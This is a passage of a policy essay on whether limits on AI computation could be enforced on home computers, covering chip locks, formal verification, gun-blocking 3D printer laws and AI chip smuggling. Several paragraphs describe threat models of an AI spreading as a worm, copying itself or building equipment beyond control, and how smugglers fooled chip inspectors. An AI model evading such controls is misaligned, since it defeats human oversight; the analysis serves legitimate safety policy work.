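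The guarantee processor could block the chip unless its owner installed an update about every three months, so that owners couldn't ignore changes to the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) focuses mainly on agreements between countries, which might trust such a device more than they trust each other's inspectors.

If sensors detected tampering, the device would erase its private key, so it could no longer sign receipts that anyone would believe. It could also make the chip useless by burning out many tiny fuses. The 2024 memo suggests using nanothermite, which burns at a very high temperature, and a circuit that holds back the ignition only while it has power. This might be acceptable in a data centre, but a laptop that worked that way would destroy itself if it were left unused until its battery ran down.

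False alarms would be a problem at home even with fuses. If one in 10,000 of the PCs that manufacturers are expected to ship in 2026 wrongly detected tampering each year, more than 25,000 computers a year would destroy their own processors, some of them just because their owners had dropped them.

Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the hardware should normally add about 1 to 2% to the cost of AI computing, or 5% if regulations require it. They think companies might accept 20% with strong support from their leaders. That would be $20 to $400 on a $1,999 gaming card. A company can spread the engineering costs more easily over chips that sell for $30,000 than over cheap laptops.

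David Dalrymple, one of Petrie's co-authors, came up with the original idea and hoped that the devices would enforce the rules so reliably that no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. By 2025, he and his co-authors thought important parts of this were probably infeasible, at least at first. A chip cannot observe malicious intent, because it does the same work whether someone uses an AI to find weaknesses in a computer system in order to repair them or to exploit them. Inspectors would also have to examine the devices occasionally, because nobody could justify complete trust in the physical protection until it had been widely used. For that, they would need a register of owners and locations.

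Petrie and colleagues have worked hard on locks for AI chips, but they do not want to extend the scheme to small machines. They would let small clusters run without a licence, and they conclude that "imposing restrictions on small-scale computation is practically always largely futile", because determined people can always find some unrestricted hardware.

### How far the technology had got by 2026

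The 2024 memo estimated that a concerted effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention one early prototype that measures a chip's power use. In April 2026, Ansari still judged that off-switches and on-chip meters needed basic research and development, and cited an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Ma and Forzani's slowdown circuits, published in July 2026, exist in simulation.

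Ordinary hardware has few features that could help enforce a limit. GPUs on sale in early 2026 had no trustworthy way to record how people used them, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026). Some AI chips count their own operations, but Ansari considers those counters the weakest option against a hostile owner because NVIDIA built them to help programmers find faults.

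Location checks are closer to ready. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay shows the chip's maximum possible distance from the server. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for a US law requiring such checks on AI chips, points to working prototypes on NVIDIA hardware. The checks could help catch smugglers, but they would be of little use for personal computers, because a laptop's location doesn't show what it is running.

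Governments could have a weaker system sooner by changing the firmware on existing chips. Petrie estimated in 2024 that licences could work this way within a year, because NVIDIA's H100 already seemed to have the necessary security features. He accepted that physical attacks could defeat such a system. New hardware would be safer, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to redesign AI chips and replace the old ones in leading AI work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

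### Why a home is harder than a data centre

A lock on a data-centre chip does not have to withstand every attack. The American think tank CNAS (2024) argues that it may be enough for tampering to leave permanent marks, provided that somebody occasionally inspects the chip. Seals that show tampering are much easier to make than a device that destroys itself. But inspecting the seal on a home computer would mean entering the home, so these computers would need either a device that destroys itself or a government willing to search homes.

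A limit is also harder to remove from many chips than from one. Suppose a specialist needs one day to unlock a chip. A company that wants to train a leading model on 10,000 chips would need 10,000 days of this work, and its employees might report it. Someone who wants to misuse a downloaded model at home needs to unlock only one computer, and if they ruin the first one they can buy another.

A protection that only a specialist with expensive equipment can defeat might still stop nearly everybody. The danger is greatest when the specialist's work produces a file that lets other people remove the limit without any skill, as happened with NVIDIA's driver. IFP warns of many cheap ways to undermine monitoring that does not extend into the hardware, which is a strong reason not to rely on firmware or software alone to limit home computers.

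Some small security processors, which protect secret keys for organisations such as banks, have strong physical protection. Petrie and Aarne found four on sale with the highest rating under the main US standard for such hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older one. Protecting a top gaming card this way would be harder, because it gives off nearly 600 watts of heat, which its maker would have to get out through an enclosure that detects any attempt to break in. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes affordable protection for AI chips as an unsolved problem, and protection for consumer hardware would have to be cheaper still.

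A chip's lock is much more likely to hold against an AI that spreads as a worm than against the computer's owner, because the worm would have to defeat it through software, without opening the case. A chip that requires signatures, or one with Ma and Forzani's slowdown circuits, could be useful against such an AI even if any competent engineer could disable the lock with a soldering iron in an afternoon.

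## Can a machine tell safe software from dangerous software?

Even a lock that no owner can remove is useless if it lets dangerous programs through, and harmful if it blocks ordinary ones. A good rule about software must be possible to state exactly, programmers must be able to prove that their programs obey it, and obeying it must make a program safe.

A ban on internet access meets the first two conditions but not the third, since a downloaded model can give dangerous advice offline. A rule against helping anyone make a pathogen would address the danger directly, but nobody knows how to write it so that a machine could check it.

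### Why no checker can judge every program

No checker can read any program and always tell correctly whether it will ever delete its owner's files. If one existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on a copy of itself. The program would delete the files if the verdict was "safe" and stop without touching them if the verdict was "dangerous", so the checker would be wrong either way.

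Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953, extends this to everything that programs do. If some programs have a behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every possible program whether it has that behaviour. The theorem doesn't cover facts about a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a page.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example that doesn't involve a program examining itself. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Mathematicians have been trying to prove it since 1742. A program could test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and do something forbidden only if it found an exception. That program is safe if the conjecture is true and dangerous if it is false. Pérez-Acle ran one for a million steps without incident, but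 this doesn't show that it is safe, because watching a program can reveal that it has broken a prohibition but can't rule out that it will break one later.

The theorem assumes unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. If programs may run only for a limited time, a checker can run each one in isolation until the limit and observe what it does. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must spend roughly the whole time limit on some programs, so approving a program that may run for a month could take a month.

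Most programs are much easier to judge. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, and about 1.6% of them broke a simple prohibition. Watching each program run for 128 steps caught all the violations. The hard cases are mainly programs designed to fool the checker, and a person who wants to train a dangerous AI on a locked computer has a good reason to design one.

### Refusing any program that lacks a proof

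Proof-carrying code avoids this problem because the computer doesn't have to judge every program. It runs programs with a valid proof and refuses the rest, including the Goldbach program. Omohundro made this point in the online discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson. He wrote that programmers only need to verify software they have designed to be verified, not software in general, which people often argue can't be verified.

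The Linux operating system already uses this approach for small programs that people add to its core through a system called eBPF. A verifier rejects any program that it cannot show to be safe.

Such a checker also refuses some safe programs. Pérez-Acle proves that this is unavoidable, and that at least one of the safe programs it refuses is not much longer than the checker's own rules. He also tested a very crude checker on every possible machine of a very simple type. It accepted a program only if the forbidden instruction appeared nowhere in it. This checker accepted 72% of the safe machines with three internal states but only 47% of those with five, though a better checker would accept more.

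Some refusals would be easy to fix. Suppose the hobbyist who trains a network to recognise birdsong changes her program to run until the network stops improving, instead of going through the recordings ten times. She may not be able to prove that the network will ever stop improving. But she can add a line that stops the program after 1,000 rounds at most, which makes it easy again to prove that the program will end.

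Code she didn't write is a bigger problem. Her program probably relies on free software libraries with millions of lines of code and no proofs. She could put everything inside a sandbox, a small program that runs other programs and blocks forbidden actions. A proof that the sandbox works would cover whatever ran inside it, so nobody would have to prove anything about the libraries.

A sandbox could enforce limits on computation, files and internet access, but not a rule that her network must never help anyone do harm, because it cannot recognise harm. Under that rule, the computer would have to refuse her program even though it only identifies birds.

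### When data acts as a program

Approving a program also means approving whatever its input can make it do. The Python tool described earlier is an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions from a file, so approving it means approving every Python script.

The code of a model runner, the program that loads a file of weights and does the arithmetic, can be short enough for somebody to inspect or even prove correct. But the proof would show only that the program does the arithmetic properly, not whether the weights belong to a birdsong recogniser or to a model that designs viruses.

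An authority could list permitted models and require computers to load only those. This would usefully block models whose safety training somebody had removed. But it would also block a hobbyist's network each time she retrained it, and it could not stop people from misusing a permitted model.

Banning interpreters would be far more disruptive. Web browsers run programs from nearly every site they visit, and many games let players write their own additions. Spreadsheets can also act as interpreters. The programmer Ishan Anand used ordinary Excel formulas to build the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Doctorow's argument about processors therefore also applies to flexible applications.

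Such workarounds are usually slow. Like a speed limit, their slowness would hinder training much more than it would hinder a patient attacker who needs only one answer.

The best solution is still a restricted interpreter. If it stops after 10^15 FLOP and cannot reach the internet, every script it runs has the same limits, so nobody has to read the scripts. Limits on a program's resources also apply to whatever it does with its data, but approval of the program's purpose does not.

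### Rules a computer can enforce

The first four rules in this table are precise enough for a computer to enforce today, but each still allows something a regulator might want to prevent.

| Rule | How a computer can enforce it | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Use at most 8 gigabytes of memory | Refuse requests for more | Running a small language model |
| Do at most 10^15 FLOP | Count operations and stop | Running the program again |
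| Never use the internet | Block the connection | Displaying dangerous instructions |
| Open only one folder | Block access to other files | Loading weights from that folder |
| Never help anyone cause harm | No known method | Depends on the definition of harm |

An operating system can enforce the first four while a program runs, without any proof. With a proof, the computer can instead check once before the program runs, and the proof can guarantee that the program won't stop halfway because it has reached a limit.

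Counting the operations in each run of a program separately would not be enough. Someone could run a program of 10^15 FLOP ten million times, saving the results each time, and reach 10^22 FLOP in about three years on a good gaming card. To prevent this, the computer would have to keep a running total. If the limit were 10^20 FLOP a year, the hobbyist could train her network 50 times every evening and use only about a thousandth of it. But a game that kept the card working at 10^14 FLOP/s for two hours a day would reach the limit in less than five months. The computer would have to either cut off gamers or distinguish games from AI, which is difficult if people disguise their programs.

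The last rule in the table is hard even if it only covers harm to other computers. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of proof-carrying code described a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to an online database and happens to trigger an undiscovered bug, which makes the database fail. Proving in advance that a program will never do this would require a complete description of every system it might contact. Proving that the program itself cannot be hacked is much easier, because the proof only has to describe that program.

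Pérez-Acle suggests writing rules about something a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. A finite record can show that the program has complied, and nothing it does later can change that. A regulator could apply this idea by requiring training programs to declare their size before they start. But the computer would still need a way to recognise a training program that declared nothing.

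### The dispute over proofs of AI safety

The most ambitious attempt to prove things about harm is Guaranteed Safe AI, which Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, including Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro, set out in a 2024 paper. The approach has three parts: a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a proof that, according to the model, the AI will meet the specification. A specification might say that using the AI must not raise the probability of some disaster by more than one in a million compared with doing nothing.

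Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal verification can prove things only about symbols, not about the physical world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the lander's software fail, but they proved nothing about whether it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and he cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. If both figures are right, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

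Biology is harder to model than a landing. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which was a major achievement. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Dickson concludes that nobody will soon prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless to people. He also doubts that anyone could write a proof against misinformation, since even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context.

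He also points out that a proof about a machine's design does not show that the physical machine matches the design. Somebody would have to inspect it, which is much harder to arrange for a home computer than for one in a laboratory.

One commenter thought Dickson had attacked a more extreme proposal than the one supporters had made. The supporters had suggested DNA machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which does not require simulating a human body. This reply is fair, because a machine could compare each order with a list of known pathogens, and somebody could prove that it never skips the comparison. But the list would not include a new pathogen designed by an AI, which is one of the main dangers people want to prevent.

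Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion. He wanted to protect infrastructure from attack by AI, and thought provably secure hardware would let people firmly limit how much computing power an AI has and whether it can copy itself. Another participant objected that an AI might build its own equipment somewhere out of reach. Omohundro accepted that this could be a huge problem, and thought the period before all AIs run on proven infrastructure would be the most dangerous.

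Omohundro's narrower goal looks much more achievable than proving that an AI will do no harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) supports this judgement, noting that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems will behave, though they may become useful with more work. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes verified software but doesn't think it can replace research on making AI itself safe.

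The British government's research agency ARIA has also changed its plans. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks proofs about its actions. Ammann explains in a May 2026 revision of *Safeguarded AI* that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for writing and checking proofs, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. This doesn't show that a gatekeeper is technically impossible, but a rule for every home computer would need at least as much political agreement, which ARIA no longer counts on.

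### Proofs became much cheaper in 2026

Until recently, writing proofs took so much work that requiring them for ordinary software was impractical. Proving that the seL4 operating system kernel is correct took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

In March 2026, Leonardo de Moura reported in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI had rewritten zlib, a widely used file-compression program, and proved its version correct (de Moura, 2026). He created Lean, the language in which the AI wrote both the program and the proof. The conversion took about a week and the proof ran to 32,000 lines, according to a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026). The rule the AI proved fits on one line: compressing and then decompressing a file must give back the original.

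That rule leaves a lot out, since a program that returned every file unchanged would obey it without compressing anything. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes an experiment that used Claude to look for bugs in the AI's version. The experimenter first removed the proofs and documentation so that Claude would not give up on finding bugs in verified code. The application code had no memory errors in 105 million runs, but the experiment found two bugs outside what the proofs covered (quoted in jmason.ie, 2026). One could let an attacker stop the program from working, because nobody had written a rule against it. The other was in Lean's own supporting software, which the proofs assumed was correct.

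Much larger proofs followed. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof has about 17 million lines and that Alpöge does not yet understand all of it. Several independent programs checked the reasoning. The checkers also confirmed that the statement in the code matched the hypothesis Riemann proposed in 1859.

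That last step was possible because mathematicians already agreed on exactly what the hypothesis says. There is no agreed mathematical statement of "this program will not cause harm" to check a proof against, and AI does not yet seem able to write one reliably. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatically translating plain-language rules into formal ones usually produces the right form but often the wrong meaning. If the rule is wrong, even a flawless proof that a program follows it could lead people to trust a dangerous program.

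Cheap proofs would still help hobbyists comply with resource limits, and companies could use them to remove many of the security holes that an AI might use to spread. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) predicts that AI coding tools will make such proofs practical for many systems that were previously too expensive to verify, but says proofs cannot eliminate every risk.

### Blocking guns in 3D printers

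Two American states have recently passed laws that could require hobby machines such as 3D printers to check what their owners are making. A 3D printer builds objects from thin layers of plastic or other material, and people can use one to make gun parts without serial numbers. The campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety found that police recovered about ten times as many 3D-printed guns in 2024 as in 2020.

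New York's governor signed the first of these laws in May 2026, and California's governor signed another on 26 September. Neither law requires anything of 3D printer manufacturers yet. In New York, a working group must first study whether the technology can work, according to *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026).

California's law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), would require every new 3D printer to run a detection program on each file. The printer could not start until the program had determined that the file would not produce a gun or a device for converting one into a machine gun. But the requirement depends on ASTM International, which writes technical standards, publishing a standard that shows the detection technology is feasible. The state must start checking for one by July 2027. Once there is a standard, the state would have up to two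 years to write detailed rules, and the ban on selling printers that don't comply would start a year after that. If a standard appeared by July 2027 and the state took all the time allowed, the ban would begin in mid-2030. If there is no standard by July 2029, the state can stop checking.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes an earlier, much more specific version of the bill. The detector would have had to recognise known gun files and modified copies of them. The state would have set acceptable error rates, but could not have required the detector to catch every gun. One permitted design would have made each printer accept instructions from only one authorised "slicer", the program that turns a three-dimensional design into instructions for the printer. Without that restriction, an owner could avoid a detector in one slicer by using another,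 just as a computer's owner could get around software approval by running any script in an approved interpreter. Legislators removed these details before the final vote, along with a provision that would have made it a crime to disable the detector in order to make guns.

People who use 3D printers object that gun parts can look like ordinary mechanical parts, so blocking software will inevitably make mistakes. Thubron reports in *California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers* that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the earlier bill "censorware". The group warned that the bill could tie owners to the manufacturer's software, threaten free alternatives and lead companies to inspect private designs on their own servers. David Tobin, who runs a community manufacturing group, argues in *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting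 3D Printed Guns* that the state should enforce its existing laws against making guns rather than restrict everyone's printer. Everytown replies that the blocking technology already exists and that the law would make manufacturers use it.

False alarms could be a serious problem even with a good detector. Suppose that one 3D-printing job in 100,000 is a gun part, and the detector catches 95% of gun parts but blocks 1% of harmless objects. In ten million jobs, it would stop 95 of the 100 gun parts and about 100,000 harmless objects, or more than 1,000 for each gun part stopped.

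Gun designs are easier to detect than dangerous AI models. California law defines a firearm, and a gun's shape is usually visible in its design file. Nobody can tell what a model will help people do by looking at its weights. A gun detector, like a banknote detector, is also useful even if it misses some files.

California requires that the technology be shown to work before it becomes compulsory, and the same condition would be sensible for a software check on home computers. Limits on memory, files and internet access could meet that condition now, but a check meant to recognise dangerous AI could not.

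## Would a black market defeat the rules?

A speed limit or a software check works only on computers that have it. Someone who wants a computer without one could keep an old machine, buy from a smuggler, import from a country outside the agreement or, in principle, find a secret factory. At first, old machines would be by far the largest source.

### Old computers

If PCs last about five years, the 2025 rate of sales implies that about 1.5 billion are in use. None of them would have the new limit on the day it took effect. Berglas wanted to destroy old processors for this reason, but a government unwilling to do that would have to wait for them to wear out. A simple model gives an idea of how long this would take:

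S = S₀ × (1 − r)^t

Here S₀ is the number of unrestricted machines at the start, r is the share that owners retire each year, t is the time in years and S is the number left. If owners retire 15% a year and nobody makes replacements, 0.85^10 or about 20% would remain after ten years, which is roughly 300 million PCs. The assumed 15% is lower than the roughly 20% that a five-year life suggests, because people would probably take better care of a computer they couldn't replace.

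| Share retired each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 15% (assumed above) | 44% | 20% | 4% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

These figures understate how easy it would be to get an unrestricted machine, because people who wanted one could buy it from people who didn't care whether their machine was restricted. Prices would rise as the stock shrank, but with 300 million unrestricted machines still in use after ten years, nearly anyone with a strong reason to own one could probably get one.

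The number of black-market buyers would depend on how much the rule limited what new computers could do. If new computers were as weak as Berglas wanted, hundreds of millions of people would want an old laptop just to make video calls, and the police would have no way to pick out the few who wanted one for AI. If new computers were blocked only from training large AI models, most people would never notice, and the trade in old ones would be much smaller.

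The surviving machines would also become more useful for training. If better algorithms cut the computation needed to a third each year, the old machines together could do about 2.5 times as much training each year as the year before (0.85 × 3), even though 15% of them were lost annually. Their total capacity for training would still grow even if algorithms improved somewhat more slowly.

### Smuggled AI chips

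The best evidence on smuggling comes from US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, CNAS, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but says the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

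Grunewald and Fist built this estimate from news reports and online advertisements. Journalists had found around 70 sellers in China openly offering banned chips, and they themselves found 132 listings on three Chinese websites. They assumed there were 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The middle of each range on a logarithmic scale is about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month each, or 117,000 chips a year in total.

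They also gave a one-in-five chance to a second route operating alongside the first, in which one to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia would each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and secretly send 40 to 99% of them to China. A computer repeatedly drew random values for all these quantities to produce the range of possible totals.

Later evidence suggests that Grunewald and Fist's figure wasn't too high, even though they said they had concentrated on how smuggling could succeed rather than how it could fail. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that about 169,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025. It put the total by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That was about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

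The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI reused some of Grunewald and Fist's assumptions about sellers. But Epoch AI also made a separate calculation from indictments and investigative reports, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or missing. Its central estimate assumed that about a quarter of all diversion had come to light, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. It considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible, so the total remains very uncertain.

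Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that was sending them on to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, but NVIDIA counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States and says it follows the export rules.

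Prosecutors also charged three Chinese nationals in November 2025 with smuggling chips through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Trade records also suggest smuggling through Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

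A single buyer can get a large quantity of smuggled chips. Grunewald and Fist describe an order from a company in eastern China for 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A Malaysian broker helped the buyer set up a shell company with its own website and email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre so that any NVIDIA inspectors would find the chips where they were supposed to be. Some weeks later, the chips went to China.

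Smuggling on this scale weakens the argument that a rule can succeed just by stopping any one buyer from getting large quantities. But the US government was not trying very hard to stop it. It spent $55 million on enforcing all its export controls in 2024, and one officer covered the whole of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers could spend over fifteen times as much on smuggling AI chips as the government could spend on stopping them. The government would presumably hire more officers if it believed humanity's survival was at stake.

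### Tracking chips after they are sold

The United States is close to requiring chip makers to track their exports. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a location or inventory check for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress has yet to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for the past half century.

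Infobae reports that companies could comply through inspections, sworn statements or a signal from the chip. The Malaysian broker's rented data centre suggests a single inspection is not enough. A smuggler would presumably sign a false statement, but a signal is harder to fake. In March, an industry group that includes NVIDIA called the requirements potentially unworkable, but Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could meet them.

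On 30 November, NVIDIA said it would require many foreign cloud companies to install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved more than that in 2025 alone. NVIDIA has not said what will happen to customers who don't comply.

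Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that smugglers could disable a chip's location signal or route it through another computer to disguise where it came from. Rerouting would not work against a check that times the chip's response, because the added delay could only make the chip seem farther away. Disabling the signal would work, but the owner would then have to explain why a registered chip had stopped responding. Hoefer's other objection, that honest companies would bear most of the cost, is harder to answer.

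The bill would help officials find smuggled chips but would not let them turn the chips off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to check for a licence before connecting.

Companies can also rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says some Chinese companies do this. On 17 November, the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments to countries these companies had used, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

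### Would limits on home computers leak more?

Data-centre chips are fewer and more expensive than consumer GPUs, and their makers sell mainly to companies, whose identities they can check. Owners of consumer GPUs often resell them to strangers. Grunewald and Fist propose that owners report to the US government when more than 100 controlled chips move or change hands abroad within three months. A similar rule for PCs would not apply to any household. A rule that covered single machines would require hundreds of millions of reports a year for new PCs alone, and more for second-hand ones.

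In October 2023, NVIDIA confirmed that new US export controls would require licences for a gaming card, the RTX 4090, as well as for its data-centre chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Confirms New US Controls Will Affect Some of Its Chips, Products* (2023). But Americans can still buy the card freely, so this example shows little about whether a government could keep such cards from its own citizens.

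In other respects, smuggling would probably be less of a problem for home computers than it is for AI chips. Epoch AI says that smuggled servers may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, although Grunewald and Fist cite reports of much smaller mark-ups. At Epoch AI's rates, a smuggler would gain $15,000 to $30,000 on a $30,000 chip but only $1,000 to $2,000 on a $2,000 gaming card. A smuggler of gaming cards would therefore need far more customers to make the same money.

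Selling the banned chips is also legal inside China, so sellers can advertise them. If every major country enforced a limit on home computers, a smuggler would have to hide from the police in both the country of origin and the destination. A seller of old laptops would have an easier time, because most people would see nothing wrong with selling a machine they had bought legally.

### Countries outside the agreement

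A country that refused to join could make unrestricted computers indefinitely. If that country were China, its AI companies would hardly need a black market. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that China's AI companies need about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, close to a colleague's count of the supply. If all that capacity could work on one job at 30% of its rated speed, it would finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about a day and a half.

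China could also make home computers in large numbers. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively estimated that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would be able to process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. Each wafer, a disc of silicon that is cut into chips, has room for about 600 laptop processors of 100 square millimetres. If half of them worked, 45,000 wafers a month would yield about 160 million processors a year, nearly two-thirds of the number of PCs that IDC expects manufacturers to ship worldwide in 2026.

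China's chip production capacity also has other uses. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* describes a plan to get at least 80% of the technology for new AI data centres from Chinese suppliers, which could strain that capacity. Still, an agreement without China could not keep unrestricted computers off the world market for long.

Most other countries have no advanced chip factories, so they would have to import chips, which members of the agreement could refuse to sell them. Scher and colleagues also propose sanctions against countries that stay out. They think that if the United States alone stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the rules elsewhere, they expect the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of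 years.

### Secret factories

Unrestricted machines are least likely to come from secret factories. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Three companies dominate computer memory, down from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s. Chips are made in rooms cleaner than an operating theatre because a single speck of dust can destroy one. A new factory takes two to four years to build.

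Even legal buyers have trouble getting enough chips. TSMC reportedly turned down requests for more manufacturing capacity from NVIDIA and Broadcom, which both design AI chips. A criminal group could not make up the shortfall by manufacturing chips in a small workshop.

Getting a legal factory to make forbidden chips is more realistic. Grunewald and Fist cite evidence that TSMC made two to three million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI processors, enough for about 750,000 to 1.1 million finished chips. That is at least five times as many chips as they think smugglers took into China in 2024. US officials were investigating TSMC's role when Grunewald and Fist wrote. To prevent such orders, inspectors would need to know who was really behind each one, as well as where the factories were.

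The difficulty of making advanced chips would help much less to enforce a limit as low as Cogliati's, because chips from old factories can easily exceed it.

### What Plan A's estimate leaves out

Plan A's estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips depends partly on how visible most of them are. According to Astral Codex Ten, they are in enormous data centres, some of which use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Outsiders can already find many of these buildings. A team at Epoch AI maps them from satellite images and building permits, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

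The estimate looks optimistic given the smuggling figures. Inspectors would use customer records to trace the remaining chips, but those records could lead to a front company in Malaysia when the chip is in China. If a third of China's computing power was smuggled, inspectors would have to find more than 95% of the smuggled part to leave only 1.5% of the total untraced, even if they found everything else. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators and journalists have so far uncovered only a quarter of smuggling.

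Plan A would give inspectors a big advantage over today's investigators, because China would have agreed to let them in. Smuggled chips also have to run somewhere, and a large group of them needs as much power and cooling as the same number of legal chips. Inspectors could therefore find over 95% of smuggled chips, but customer records alone would not be enough.

The 98.5% also applies only to AI chips, not to laptops, phones or gaming cards. Even if a government traced every AI chip, it might not know who already has a capable open-weight model downloaded at home.

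### Which leaks matter

A single leaked machine may be harmless or very dangerous, depending on what its owner wants to do. The table shows how long different amounts of leaked hardware would take to complete each of two training runs. It assumes the machines work together perfectly, a gaming card sustains 10^14 FLOP/s, and an H100 sustains three times as much.

| Leaked hardware | Time for a run of 10^24 FLOP | Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP |
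|---|---|---|
| 1 gaming card | 317 years | 32,000 years |
| 56 H100s | 1.9 years | 190 years |
| 2,400 H100s | 16 days | 4.5 years |
| 660,000 H100s | 85 minutes | 6 days |

One unrestricted gaming card is not enough to train a frontier model, so a rule against such training can still work even if millions of people each buy a card on the black market. Pooling the cards could make the training possible, but organising enough of them in secret would be difficult.

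The leak in the second row is about as large as one that C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found in Chinese government records. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips for a total of $1.7 million. A single laboratory with all of those chips could not train a leading model, even if they were all H100s. The buyer of 2,400 H100s, however, could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in just over two weeks.

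Misusing a downloaded model takes only one gaming card. A rule that kept 99.9% of unrestricted machines away from dangerous people could still fail because one got through.

Even a rule that some people evade might reduce this danger if it discouraged most of those who would otherwise try. Suppose that 1,000 people would use a downloaded model to attempt a catastrophe, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If the trouble of finding an unrestricted computer deters 900 of them, the chance falls to 1%. But if a better model gives each person a 1 in 100 chance, a catastrophe is almost certain without the rule and still has a 63% chance with it.

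Deterring nine in ten would-be attackers would be hard in the first decade, when they could use the computers they already owned. It would become easier as those machines wore out, but by then better models might run on whatever hardware was left.

An AI that spread as a worm would not need a black market. It could use any old computer that lacked the new protection, with or without the owner's consent, and on the assumption above, 300 million of those would remain after ten years. A government could reduce the number faster by offering free replacements, since most owners don't want to keep a machine that an intruder could take over.
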